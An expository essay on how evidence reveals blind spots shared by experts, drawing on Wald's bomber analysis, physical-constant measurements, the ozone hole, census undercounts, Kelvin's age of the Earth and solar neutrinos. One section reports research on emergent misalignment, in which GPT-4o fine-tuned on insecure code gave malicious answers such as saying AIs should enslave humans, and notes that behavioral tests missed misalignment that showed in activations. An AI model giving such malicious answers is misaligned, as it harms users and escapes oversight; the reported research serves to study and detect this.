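A gap in a record can also be evidence if there is reason to expect something there. In a popular story from the Second World War, the American military wanted to armor its bombers where returning planes had the most bullet holes. The mathematician Abraham Wald advised armoring the engines, where returning planes had few holes, because planes hit there had not come back.

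In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman finds little evidence for the dramatic parts of this story. Wald's memoranda are highly technical and contain no recommendations for the military. But W. Allen Wallis, who belonged to the same wartime research group, later confirmed that the military had been inclined to protect the aircraft parts with the most hits, and that Wald had worked out how to estimate which parts were really vulnerable.

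Casselman follows a 1984 guide to the memoranda by Marc Mangel and Francisco Samaniego, and works through one of Wald's examples. Of 400 planes on a mission, 380 return. Of these, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, and 4, 2 and 2 have three, four and five. Let q be the probability that a plane survives a hit, and suppose that earlier hits make no difference. A plane then survives two hits with probability q², so the 20 planes that returned with two hits are what remains of 20/q² planes. Wald assumed that enemy fire had brought down all the missing planes. That means 80 planes took hits, the 60 that returned with damage and the 20 that did not return:

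32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80.

The solution is about 0.85, so each hit had about a 15% chance of bringing down a plane.

Nobody could have worked this out from the returning planes alone, because the calculation also needs the number of planes lost. If the same 380 planes had come back with the same damage from a mission of 380, the right-hand side would be 60 and q would be 1, meaning that hits never bring down a plane.

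Finding the vulnerable parts requires a second outside fact, which is how enemy hits are spread over the plane. In another invented example, *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980) again sets q at 0.85 and assumes that each part receives hits in proportion to its area. The chance of surviving a hit on a particular part is then 0.85 times that part's share of the hits on returning planes, divided by its share of the area.

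| Part | Share of area | Share of hits on returning planes | Chance of surviving a hit there |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engines** | 26.9% | 19.3% | 61% |
| **Fuselage** | 34.6% | 38.6% | 95% |
| **Fuel system** | 15.4% | 15.4% | 85% |
| **Everything else** | 23.1% | 26.7% | 98% |

We can infer that the engines are the weak point because they have fewer holes than expected for their area. Wald also explained why we need to know how hits are expected to be distributed. Suppose a plane has two parts, and all the holes on returning planes are in the first. Either the enemy never hits the second part, or every hit there is fatal, and the returning planes look the same either way. Wald suggested studying how the guns scatter their fire, or shooting dummy bullets at a plane and recording where they land.

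The same reasoning applies to a list of software defects. Suppose the code that handles money makes up 40% of a program but accounts for only 5% of the reported defects. The reviewers may share a blind spot for errors about money, or the programmers may have taken special care with that code. The gap suggests a blind spot only if someone has an independent reason to expect more defects there, such as experience with similar programs. Planting defects in the code would serve the same purpose as the dummy bullets, as long as they were the right kind.

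### Old errors found by a new kind of checker

Any error that a new kind of checker finds in old work is one that earlier checkers missed. This now matters in practice for software, because AI models can search code that people and fuzzers have checked for years.

Forecasts based on the old search do not predict such a burst of discoveries. In a small example from Böhme's experiment, AFL had run 70.5% of the statements in the image software after ten minutes, and the forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%. The actual figure was 83.3%. Most of the other forecasts were within one percentage point, but this one failed because AFL had adapted its inputs and was no longer searching the same way.

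How much a burst of newly found errors should lower confidence in the earlier checks depends on how many errors there are and how many checks each one survived. Suppose a program has gone through ten yearly reviews, and its owners believe that each review has an independent 50% chance of catching any given flaw. A flaw in the original code would then have a 1 in 1,024 chance of escaping all ten. If an AI model now finds one such flaw, that is unsurprising, because the program may have started with a thousand. If it finds 40, the program would have had to start with about 41,000 for the owners to be right. If their records show that reviewers fixed only 2,000, the reviews must have been much worse at catching these 40 flaws than the owners believed.

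That does not prove that the reviewers could never catch such flaws. If each review had a 5% chance of catching a given flaw, about 60% of the flaws would still be there after ten years. The owners would have learned that their 50% figure was wrong for some flaws, but not whether another ten reviews of the same kind would be worth paying for.

The 40 flaws also do not show how many remain. Suppose the owners try the AI model on old versions of the program, and it finds 90% of the flaws that the reviewers had caught. The formula for two reviewers then estimates that everyone has missed 40 × 10/90, or about 4. But this assumes that the model is just as good at finding flaws that the reviewers missed. If it finds only one in ten of those, the same 40 findings would mean that 360 remain.

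If the number of new discoveries later falls, the flaws may be running out, or the model may have found nearly all of those it can find. Even a very thorough checker cannot detect some flaws. Böhme mentions a hacker who stole $31 million from the Ethereum platform in 2017 by exploiting a flaw in a program. The protocol that the program carried out had a formal proof of security, but that proof could not have revealed a mistake in the program itself.

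## Results that surprise everyone

The program's owners learned something from the 40 old flaws in the last example because they had already assumed that each review had a 50% chance of catching a given flaw. Experiments can test the expectations of a whole field in the same way. If everyone who understands a subject thinks a result is very unlikely and it happens anyway, they were unlucky, the experiment was faulty, or they shared a mistake.

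When a result surprises every forecaster, the cause is probably something they share, such as a theory, a course of training or a habit of testing some things and not others. A result that surprises only some of them is weaker evidence of a shared mistake, because the others evidently had better information or a better theory.

### What a 1-in-1,000 result implies

Suppose scientists give a 5% probability to the catch-all hypothesis, that the truth is something nobody has thought of. All the known theories give a certain result a chance of 1 in 1,000, and the result occurs. If q is the chance of the result under the catch-all, Bayes' rule gives

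P(catch-all | result) = 0.05q / (0.05q + 0.95 × 0.001).

| Chance of the result under the catch-all (q) | Probability of the catch-all after the result |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 2% | 51% |
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% |

Nobody can calculate q for theories that haven't been stated yet. The exact value hardly matters when q is high, since any q above 10% makes a shared mistake by far the most likely explanation. But q can also be very low. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets, the winning ticket had only a 1 in 1,000 chance, but its win is no reason to doubt the draw, because an unknown flaw in the draw would usually make that ticket no more likely to win. If the ticket belonged to the organizer's sister, q would be higher, because people can easily imagine that many flaws they haven't identified would favor her.

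People can easily set q too high once they know the result, because before the experiment the catch-all's probability was divided among all the surprises that might occur. If 50 were equally plausible, each had at most a 2% chance, which leaves the scientists at about even odds.

The number of experiments also matters. A field that runs 500 a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a result this strange, has a 39% chance of getting at least one by luck alone. If someone then points to the strangest result of the year, the likelihood ratio is at most about 2.5, and the probability of a shared mistake rises from 5% to no more than 12%.

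### A check that needs no rival theory

The statistician George Box proposed a way to criticize a model without guessing at q. *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980) divides a statistical model into two parts. Analysts use one to estimate unknown quantities, on the assumption that the model is right. They use the other, the model's predictions about the data, to find out whether it is wrong. If θ stands for the unknown quantities, the predicted probability of data y is

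p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ,

which averages over all the values that θ might have. The analyst then calculates how often the model would produce data at least as improbable as those actually observed:

Pr[p(Y) ≤ p(y observed)].

If data like those observed would be very improbable under a model, either something rare has happened or the model is wrong. Analysts often apply the same reasoning to one feature of the data, such as the spread of its values. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, hold that people should rely on a model's estimates only after its predictions have survived such checks.

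An exercise in Lancaster University's *Week 3* tests whether a Poisson model fits tumor counts of 1, 2, 0, 4 and 8 in five mice of the same strain. The model assumes that tumors occur at random and at the same average rate in every mouse. If that were true, 15 tumors would be spread this unevenly over five mice only about 0.9% of the time. This is a reason to doubt the model, even without another theory of tumors. Some mice may be more susceptible, or somebody may have counted the fifth mouse's tumors wrongly.

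Box (1982) argued that Bayes' rule can compare the plausibility of two or more stated models but cannot do the most essential part of criticism, because all its conclusions depend on those models. His own check has a different limitation. The 0.9% corresponds to the 1 in 1,000 in the earlier calculation, not to the probability that the Poisson model is true, so anyone who wants the probability of a mistake still has to supply the other two numbers.

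A model can also pass because the analyst checked the wrong feature. Many analysts fit a model to the data and then check whether it would reproduce the same data. *Gelman at the PSA* (2016) reports the complaint that this uses the data twice and therefore misses many faults. The statistician Andrew Gelman replies that the check covers a feature that the model fits almost automatically. A Poisson model fitted to the mouse tumor counts will match their average of about three per mouse, so someone who checked only the average would find nothing wrong. If all the analysts in a field check the same features, they will all miss the same faults.

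### Physical constants outside their error ranges

For more than a century, physicists have reported measured values with a range of uncertainty to show how large they expect their errors to be. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old values of physical constants with later, more precise ones. They counted a surprise whenever the new value was more than 2.3 of the old standard deviations from the old value. If physicists had judged their errors correctly and the errors followed a bell curve, about 2% of the comparisons would have been surprises, but surprises were much more common.

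The speed of light is the best-known case. Measurements between 1935 and 1941 converged on a value 17 kilometers per second below the one accepted today, so comparing them did not reveal the error. After the war, new methods based on microwaves and radar gave the higher value. Some physicists had earlier proposed that the speed of light was changing over time, which would also explain why old and new measurements disagreed.

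Similarly, in one series of measurements described by Cherry (1995), each investigator's best value lay outside the limits that the previous investigator had reported. In *Systematic errors in physical constants*, the statistician W. J. Youden wrote that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by a large multiple of the error they had estimated. He added that a laboratory's tidiness would have been just as good a guide to its actual error as its own estimate.

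In *Not Normal* (2016), the physicist David C. Bailey collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, along with a set of 320 measurements of seven physical constants. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, he divided their difference by their combined uncertainty. This shows how often two results contradict each other, even when the true value is unknown.

| | More than 2 times the stated uncertainty | More than 3 times | More than 5 times |
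|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical constants** | 22% | 14% | 7.8% |
| **Particle physics** | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| **Medical research** | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| **Comparisons between laboratories** | 35% | 23% | 12% |
| **Expected from a bell curve** | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |

Small disagreements between measurements are a few times more common than a bell curve predicts, but very large ones are tens of thousands of times more common. The physical constants do badly partly because Newton's gravitational constant is notoriously hard to measure. Bailey also found the pattern in recent results, so old and careless work does not explain it.

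The true errors may be larger still, because, as Bailey writes, "multiple measurements may all agree but all be (somewhat) wrong". Physics measurements agree better when they are published close together in time, which suggests that shared methods or expectations make the results more alike. The laboratories in the fourth row, which did not know what value to expect, disagreed most. That fits the same explanation, though they were also measuring different kinds of things, such as contaminants in food.

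### When the experiment is at fault

These figures make any single surprise less convincing, because faulty measurements are common. In 1996 a German team reported a value for the gravitational constant that differed from the accepted one by 50 times the uncertainty. According to Bailey, the team needed eight years to trace the discrepancy to a plausible but wrong assumption about one part of its apparatus. Physicists also withdrew an early claim that neutrinos travel faster than light, though the discrepancy was about six times the stated uncertainty.

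Suppose one experiment in 100 gives a result as strange as the one in the earlier calculation because the experiment is faulty. If q is 10%, the surprising result then raises the probability of a shared mistake from 5% to 34%, instead of 84%. If a second laboratory gets the same result and has no fault in common with the first, the probability rises to about 83%, because two independent faults would both produce that result only once in 10,000 times.

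Sometimes an unexpected reading from the equipment reveals an error that everyone had missed. During the first five years of experiments at LEP, a particle collider near Geneva, nobody considered that local trains might affect measurements of the mass of a particle called the Z boson. Then better monitoring showed unexpected changes in the accelerator's magnetic field. After a long investigation, physicists found that electric current was leaking from the railway lines and flowing through the collider's vacuum pipe. Repeating the measurement on the same machine would not have removed the error.

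### Insecure code and broad misbehavior

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported a result that surprised AI researchers and has since been replicated. They gave GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's stronger models, extra training on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for simple code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. The trained model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. It answered that AIs should enslave humans when asked for its thoughts about humans and AI, and it listed leading Nazis when asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

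*Emergent Misalignment* (Evans, 2025) describes controls run to find the cause. Training on secure code had no such effect. The effect also nearly disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code and gave a reason, such as a class on computer security. The model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests, so the training had not simply removed its safeguards.

Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to predict the result without telling them what it was, and the researchers did not expect it. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans calls this "a little survey" and says he knows of no theory that predicted the result. The survey is good evidence that researchers were surprised, but Evans gives no numbers, so it can't provide a figure comparable to the 1 in 1,000.

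Other groups have produced the effect with different models and training data, so a faulty experiment is no longer a plausible explanation. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) trained three models on harmful advice, one each for medicine, finance and sports. Each model answered 168 questions on other subjects eight times, and 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the answers were misaligned, respectively.

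The surprise also had practical consequences. Anthropic had been using "helpful-only" models, which answer every request, to find out how dangerous its models would be without safeguards. Evans says these models turned out to be somewhat malicious, which Anthropic had neither intended nor realized. Researchers had assumed they could train a model to do one bad thing without changing the rest of its character. The experiment showed that they were wrong, but it didn't show which of their other assumptions to doubt.

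### What people remember expecting

Once the result was public, many people said they would have expected it. *On Emergent Misalignment* describes such replies on Twitter and argues that most of the people who wrote them misrepresented what they had previously thought. Evans could answer them by pointing to the survey.

The referees for *Nature* also disagreed about how surprising the finding was. In the *Peer Review File*, one calls it "very surprising". Another described an "unexpected generalisation effect" in the first round, but wrote in the second that it "isn't surprising" that a narrow set of examples can make a model unlearn refusals, because earlier work had found a single internal direction that controls whether models refuse requests. Betley and colleagues replied that this was a different phenomenon, because a model that has lost its refusals helps people who ask for something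 harmful, whereas theirs gave harmful answers to people who hadn't asked for anything harmful.

The reply is convincing about the difference, since their model still refused most harmful requests. But the referee's argument raises a problem for anyone who wants to count surprises. The earlier work was available to everyone in 2024, and it is easy to see how it leads to the new result once you know the result. Without a record from before the experiment, there is no good way to tell whether anyone had made that connection.

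A larger set of records comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts between June and October 2022. Some were subject specialists, and others were superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with what happened on four measures of AI progress, the first three of which are standard tests for language models.

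| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups gave each of the four outcomes less than a 50% chance, and both were furthest off on the Olympiad. Faster progress in AI makes all four more likely, so it is safer to treat them as one surprise than as four independent ones. By the superforecasters' figures, the chance that all four would happen was at most 2.3%, their figure for the least likely outcome. If the outcomes had been independent, it would have been about 1 in 32,000.

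The specialists did better than the superforecasters on AI, though perhaps not because they knew more about it. In the same tournament, both groups overestimated climate technology, the specialists by more. The specialists forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The specialists expected faster progress in both fields, so some of their success on AI may have come from general optimism about technology.

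Combining forecasts improved accuracy considerably, as it usually does. But it could not correct the forecasts for AI, because the specialists and the superforecasters were wrong in the same direction. Any average of their probabilities lies between the two columns of the table, so it is wrong in that direction too.

### The low ozone readings over Antarctica

People can also see a surprising result and set it aside. The usual example is the hole in the ozone layer, which British scientists reported in May 1985 from measurements at Halley Bay in Antarctica. In the popular version, told in Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, NASA had programmed its computer to ignore satellite readings outside the expected range, and its scientists found the low readings only when they went back to look.

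Two NASA scientists correct this in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018). The program that processed the readings relied on 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, which covered total ozone from 200 to 650 Dobson units, the usual measure. It could not reliably process values far outside that range, so it flagged them. In June 1984, when the team processed the data for the previous September and October, the program flagged many values over Antarctica. The team noticed within hours and analyzed the problem within days.

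The NASA team had good reason to be cautious. Prevailing models predicted that total ozone would fall by about 1% per decade, and the satellite was well past its design lifetime of one year. The team ruled out a failing instrument and then looked for ground measurements. The South Pole station, which they had long trusted, had reported normal values, about twice as high as the satellite's. Those values were wrong, presumably because of an operator's mistake, and the station's scientists later withdrew them. The correct readings from Halley Bay were not in the published collection that NASA used.

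In October 1984 new data from the South Pole agreed with the satellite data, and by December the team had submitted a summary for a conference the following August. The British paper appeared before the conference. Bhartia helped produce the satellite data and so has an interest in how people tell the story, but the account is specific and the summary predates the British paper.

The delay came from checking a correct but surprising result against a faulty reference, which was more persuasive because it matched what everybody expected. There had been other chances to notice the low ozone. A member of the British team wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm the low values, but the letter went to a center that did not manage the satellite instruments, and NASA had not yet processed the relevant data anyway. A Japanese scientist had also reported unusually low ozone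 from another Antarctic station at a conference, but the report attracted little attention.

Other anomalies are never published. Bailey mentions one comparison between national laboratories that left out the results for one quantity because some laboratories had reported "incorrect results". Anyone who used the published record to estimate how often such laboratories unexpectedly disagree would get too low a figure.

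### When nothing surprising happens

A long run of expected results is stronger evidence that a field understands its subject when the tests were likely to expose its errors. Suppose there is a 30% chance that researchers share a serious blind spot, and that a set of tests would produce a surprise 5% of the time even without one. If the tests would expose a blind spot 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers its probability from 30% to about 8%. If the researchers chose the tests using the same assumptions that created the blind spot, the tests might expose it only 10% of the time, and finding nothing would lower its probability only to about 29%.

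Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment by accident, according to *Emergent misalignment evident in activations*. Someone who has trained a model to write code would normally test its code, and has no obvious reason to ask it about unrelated topics such as dinner guests. Even someone who did ask might have noticed nothing wrong. On a set of questions the team had fixed in advance, most models other than GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3% of the time or less. At 3%, a tester who asked 20 such questions once each would see no misaligned answers 54% of the time.

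Whether an error is detected also depends on the instrument. In *Emergent misalignment evident in activations*, researchers mixed harmful training examples with harmless ones in different proportions. Signs of misalignment appeared in the models' internal activity when as few as 5% of the examples were harmful, but the best behavioral tests began to detect it only at 50% or more. Between those levels, anyone who tested only behavior would have reported nothing unusual.

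Experimenters have long dealt with this problem by including some tests that they expect to be pointless. Bailey quotes the physicist N. Ernest Dorsey, who described scientists changing every condition that seems at all likely to affect a result, "and some that do not". A laboratory can run only a few tests of the second kind, and most will find nothing, but they cover conditions that it would otherwise have assumed didn't matter.

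## Disagreement with outside fields

Scientists can also test an assumption by comparing their answers with those of a field that doesn't share it. If the two fields give incompatible answers to the same question, at least one of them is wrong, which scientists could not learn from agreement within either field. But the disagreement alone doesn't show which field made the mistake, and sometimes the two were measuring slightly different things.

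### How outside records exposed gaps in the census

In October 1940 young American men had to register for the military draft, and more registered than demographers expected from that year's census. O'Hare (2014), in *Historical Examination of Net Coverage Error for Children*, describes how this alerted scholars that the census might have missed people. Daniel Price compared the two sources and found that the census had missed about 3% of men aged 21 to 35, and about 15% of Black men of those ages, according to the abstract of *Underenumeration in the Census as Indicated by Selective Service Data* (1948). The draft boards had legal powers that census takers lacked, though they had no interest in checking the census.

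Demographers now make a similar comparison with other records. For most ages, they estimate the population by taking births, subtracting deaths and adding net immigration. For children under five in 2010, O'Hare gives 21,076,000 births, 148,000 deaths and 244,000 net immigrants, a total of 21,172,000. Parents who leave a baby off the census form have usually registered the birth, so the two sources tend to miss different children.

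The Census Bureau's follow-up survey is less independent of the census, because both can miss people who avoid all official interviewers. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) describes how the bureau keeps the two operations apart and even compiles a separate address list for the survey, so that a gap in one list doesn't carry over to the other.

The table shows how Wachter calculates that both missed 3 million people in 1990, and a similar number in 2000. The figures are in millions and net, so people counted twice offset people left out.

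| | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Undercount according to the survey | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| Correction for the survey's processing errors | −3.6 | −5.5 |
| Corrected survey estimate | 1.7 | −2.2 |
| Undercount according to records | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| **Missed by both** | **3.0** | **2.5** |

The last row is the records' estimate minus the corrected survey estimate, and leaves out people whom both missed by chance.

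Two errors in the survey's 1990 estimate roughly canceled out, so comparing only the uncorrected figures would have hidden them. Processing errors, such as failing to match a person's survey and census forms, had added 3.6 million to the estimate, while about 3 million real people were missing from it. The survey's uncorrected figure of 5.3 million was higher than the 4.7 million from records, so the survey seemed to have found everyone.

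The 3 million figure also depends on every other number in the column. If the processing errors had totaled only 2.6 million, the number missed by both would have been 2 million. But the breakdown by sex and race makes a large shared error more believable, because it fits what demographers already knew about who is hard to count.

| Share of the population missed by both in 1990 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
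| **African-American** | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| **Other races** | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The census and the survey used to check it missed the same 2.2 million men and 0.8 million women, approximately. A larger survey would not have found them. The 2000 survey covered about 300,000 homes, and Wachter recommends covering about 30,000 and spending some of the savings on reducing processing errors.

### A correction that left out children

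The Census Bureau used records to correct part of the shared error. Shores (2002), in *A.C.E. Revision II*, compares the number of men per 100 women in the survey estimates and in the records. For Black adults aged 18 to 29 in 2000, the survey gave 83 and the records gave 90. The bureau therefore raised its estimate of Black men in this age group by about 8% (0.90/0.83 ≈ 1.08). With similar corrections for other groups, it added about 1.7 million men in total.

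This method assumes that the estimates for women are right, so it cannot detect women whom both the census and the survey missed. It also cannot detect missing children if both overlook boys and girls equally often. The bureau made no correction for women or for anyone under 18, although young children are the age group with the largest undercount. The Census Bureau (2022) gives these estimates for children under five:

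| Estimated undercount | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| **Survey** | 0.72% | 2.79% |
| **Records** | 4.6% | 5.4% |

Someone who relied on the survey would conclude that the undercount of young children had almost quadrupled in ten years. The records indicate that it was already severe in 2010 and grew only slightly. By 2020 it amounted to about a million children. The two methods also disagreed in 2000, when the survey showed a 0.5% overcount of children under ten and the records showed a 2.6% undercount.

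One likely reason is that the census and the survey both ask an adult to list everyone in the home, and an adult who leaves out a newborn or a grandchild once may do so again. The records are more trustworthy here because U.S. birth registration is practically complete, and births account for nearly all of the estimate.

The two methods also disagreed about young adults in 2020, but probably for a different reason. PRB's *How Accurate Was the 2020 Census* reports that the survey showed a 2.25% undercount of men aged 18 to 29, while the records showed a 0.1% overcount. The survey leaves out college dormitories and the records include their residents, so they covered different populations. The National Academies think this likely explains the disagreement, because the census had serious problems counting students that year.

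### What the records cannot show

Birth certificates record where people were born, but many people later move, so the official estimates from records cover only the nation as a whole. Children under five have had little time to move, so the Census Bureau has also tried to make estimates for them by county. Its *Most Counties Had an Undercount of Young Children in the 2020 Census* (2024) gives experimental figures for 1,927 of the 3,143 counties, 84% of which had an undercount.

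Even these figures contain location errors. The estimated undercount in Washington, DC, was almost 16%, perhaps partly because some mothers from Maryland and Virginia give birth there and officials record the babies as DC residents. The analysts also found small rural counties with a large undercount next to counties with a large overcount. They suspect officials assigned some births to the wrong county.

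The records also give only net figures. If the census misses a thousand people and counts another thousand twice, the comparison with records shows no error.

For some groups, the estimates from records are too uncertain to be useful. According to the National Academies, the 2020 figures for Hispanic children under five range from a slight overcount to a 14% undercount, depending mainly on whether a baby counts as Hispanic based on the mother alone or on either parent. For people aged 75 and over, the estimates use enrollment in Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans. The highest estimate adds an arbitrary 5% for people who may not have enrolled.

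An anchor can also share the checkers' flaw, as the proofs about anchors showed. The immigration figures in these records come partly from the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau also runs. Immigrants who avoid the census may avoid that survey too, and would then be missing from both the census and the records. This is one reason to trust the records more for young children than for adults. Wachter also considers them especially accurate for African Americans, because undocumented immigration adds few people to that group.

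Comparisons by race may become harder after 2030. In *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), the Census Bureau proposes restricting demographic questions and calls race "immaterial" to the count. Vink (2026), in *Quality of the Population Estimates in Danger After 2030*, quotes the government's own analysis, in which it concedes that omitting race and ethnicity would make later population estimates less accurate. Omitting them would also remove the census figures that demographers compare with records to estimate how many Black men the census misses. Demographers would then need to find each person's race in another source, which would have its own errors.

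### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

Demographers usually have good reason to trust birth records over a survey of young children. Deciding whom to believe is harder when two established fields disagree and each has a theory that works well on its own subject. In the nineteenth century, physicists and geologists disagreed in this way about the age of the Earth.

In 1862 Lord Kelvin calculated how long the Earth had been cooling. He assumed that it had started as hot rock at a uniform temperature T and had lost heat only by conduction through solid rock. In that case, the rate at which temperature rises with depth near the surface, G, falls as the planet ages, and the age is

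t = T² / (πκG²),

where κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. Kelvin used a starting temperature of 7,000 °F, a rise of about 1 °F for every 50 feet of depth, and a κ of 400 square feet per year. This gives about 98 million years. He allowed for anything from 20 to 400 million because the data were poor, but by 1897 he had narrowed the range to between 20 and 40 million. He also argued that the Sun could not have shone for much longer than that with any source of energy then known.

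Geologists needed more time for rivers to wear down mountains and for sediment to build up into thick layers of rock. In 1859 Darwin suggested that the erosion of a single district in southern England had taken 300 million years, though he later withdrew the figure. Many geologists gradually accepted a limit of about 100 million years, partly out of respect for Kelvin's physics, but objected when he lowered it further.

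In 1895 the engineer John Perry, who had once been Kelvin's assistant, found the weak assumption in Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age. Perry had usually told geologist friends that looking for a mistake in Kelvin's calculations was hopeless, and he examined the assumptions instead. Kelvin had assumed that heat moved as slowly deep inside the Earth as in surface rock. If the interior was partly fluid, currents could carry heat upward and keep rocks near the surface warm for much longer. Perry showed that the same measurements were then compatible with an age of two or three billion years.

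Kelvin did not accept an age anywhere near that high. Radioactive dating settled the matter, giving ages of up to about two billion years for some rocks by 1907, and it now puts the Earth's age at about 4.5 billion. Perry's objection was more important than the one people often cite, that Kelvin did not know radioactivity heats the Earth. Adding that heat to his model would have changed his answer very little. An unknown energy source did matter for his conclusion about the Sun, which is powered mainly by nuclear fusion. Kelvin had acknowledged in 1862 that such a source would change that conclusion.

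The geologists were right that Kelvin's figure was too low, but their own figure of 100 million years was also too low, by a factor of about 45. Its similarity to Kelvin's first estimate was weak evidence for either, since many geologists had adopted it partly because of him. Their objections were a good reason to doubt his assumptions, but identifying the wrong one took somebody who understood the physics.

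### The missing solar neutrinos

In the late 1960s the chemist Raymond Davis began counting neutrinos, particles that nuclear reactions in the Sun produce in enormous numbers. His detector was a tank of about 100,000 gallons of dry-cleaning fluid, deep in a gold mine in South Dakota. A neutrino occasionally turns a chlorine atom in the fluid into argon, which Davis could extract and count. He found about a third as many neutrinos as the astrophysicist John Bahcall had calculated from the standard theory of the Sun.

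Either the experiment, the theory of the Sun or the theory of neutrinos had to be wrong. Davis tested the experiment by adding known amounts of argon to the tank and recovering them. Many particle physicists suspected that the astronomers were wrong, with some reason. Most of the neutrinos that Davis could detect came from a rare reaction whose rate varies roughly as the 25th power of the temperature at the Sun's center. A core only 4% cooler than Bahcall assumed would have cut their number by about two-thirds, since 0.96²⁵ is about 0.36. A 4% error about a place nobody could see seemed more likely than a flaw in the theory of particles.

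Vladimir Gribov and Bruno Pontecorvo had suggested another answer in 1969. There is more than one type of neutrino, and Davis's tank could register only the type the Sun produces. If some neutrinos changed type on the way to Earth, they would pass through undetected. But the standard theory of particle physics gave neutrinos no mass, and without mass they could not change in this way.

The evidence slowly came to support the astronomers. Detectors in Japan, Italy and Russia, which used water or gallium instead of chlorine, also found too few neutrinos, which made a fault in Davis's tank an unlikely explanation. Studies of vibrations on the Sun's surface let astronomers infer the speed of sound inside it, which matched their models to within about half a percent. A core cool enough to explain Davis's result would not have matched those measurements.

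In 2001 and 2002, physicists at the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada settled the question with a tank of heavy water, which let them count neutrinos of the original type separately from the total of all types. The original type made up about a third of the total, and the total matched the prediction of the standard theory of the Sun. The results showed that neutrinos change type and therefore have mass, so the particle physicists' theory had been wrong on that point.

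For three decades, physicists could not tell from the size of the shortfall who was right, and more years of counting with Davis's tank would not have helped. They needed a detector for which the two explanations predicted different results. If the Sun had been producing fewer neutrinos than predicted, the Sudbury total would have been low as well.

### When an outside objection is strong evidence

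The cases suggest asking whether outsiders who disagree with a field have data and methods that differ from the field's, whether they have been right about similar questions before, and whether they would have disagreed even if the field were right. The likelihood ratio shows why each question matters.

Suppose that if the field has a shared blind spot, the outsiders have a probability h of noticing it. Suppose they also have a probability a of disagreeing for some unrelated reason, such as a mistake of their own, professional rivalry or a dislike of the conclusion. If the two are independent, then

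likelihood ratio of disagreement = [a + (1 − a)h] / a.

If the outsiders agree with the field, the ratio is (1 − a)(1 − h) / (1 − a), or 1 − h. The table starts from a 10% chance of a shared blind spot.

| Chance of noticing a blind spot (h) | Chance of disagreeing anyway (a) | Chance of a blind spot if they disagree | Chance of a blind spot if they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 48% | 2% |
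| 80% | 60% | 15% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% | 17% | 9% |
| 10% | 60% | 11% | 9% |

Outsiders who use different data and methods have a higher h, because they are less likely to share the field's blind spot. If they have a reason to disagree even when the field is right, a is higher. A record of their past judgments is useful mainly for estimating both numbers. Without one, people have to guess, and a field under criticism is likely to guess that its critics have a low h and a high a.

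The second row describes competent critics who object to most things. Their objections are weak evidence, but their rare agreement is as reassuring as anyone's. Agreement from outsiders who had little chance of noticing the problem provides little reassurance, even if they are fair-minded.

Birth registration does well on all three criteria as a check on the census count of young children. Its records come from hospitals and midwives, they are nearly complete, and the people who keep them have no dispute with the census. The geologists who rejected Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age did less well. They had different evidence, but they had no record of correctly estimating ages in years, and much of their science depended on slow processes having had plenty of time to work. A physicist in 1870 could reasonably have given their objection limited weight, though they turned out to be right.

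### The cases for and against listening to outsiders

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne gives reasons to distrust "epistemic trespassers", experts who pass judgment on questions in a field where they lack expertise. One of his examples is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for disease. Controlled trials of the vitamin in patients with advanced cancer found no benefit.

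Ballantyne argues that such people lack some of the evidence in the new field, the skills to interpret it, or both. They may not notice, because recognizing good work in a field takes much of the same knowledge as producing it. Success elsewhere can make this worse by giving them unearned confidence on the new question. In the formula, trespassers have a lower h and a higher a than their reputations suggest.

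Ballantyne also recognizes that many questions belong to more than one field, so nearly everyone who tries to answer them is trespassing to some extent. The age of the Earth was one such question, since Kelvin knew far more than the geologists about heat but far less about rocks. Ballantyne advises being more modest about such questions and working with people who have the missing expertise.

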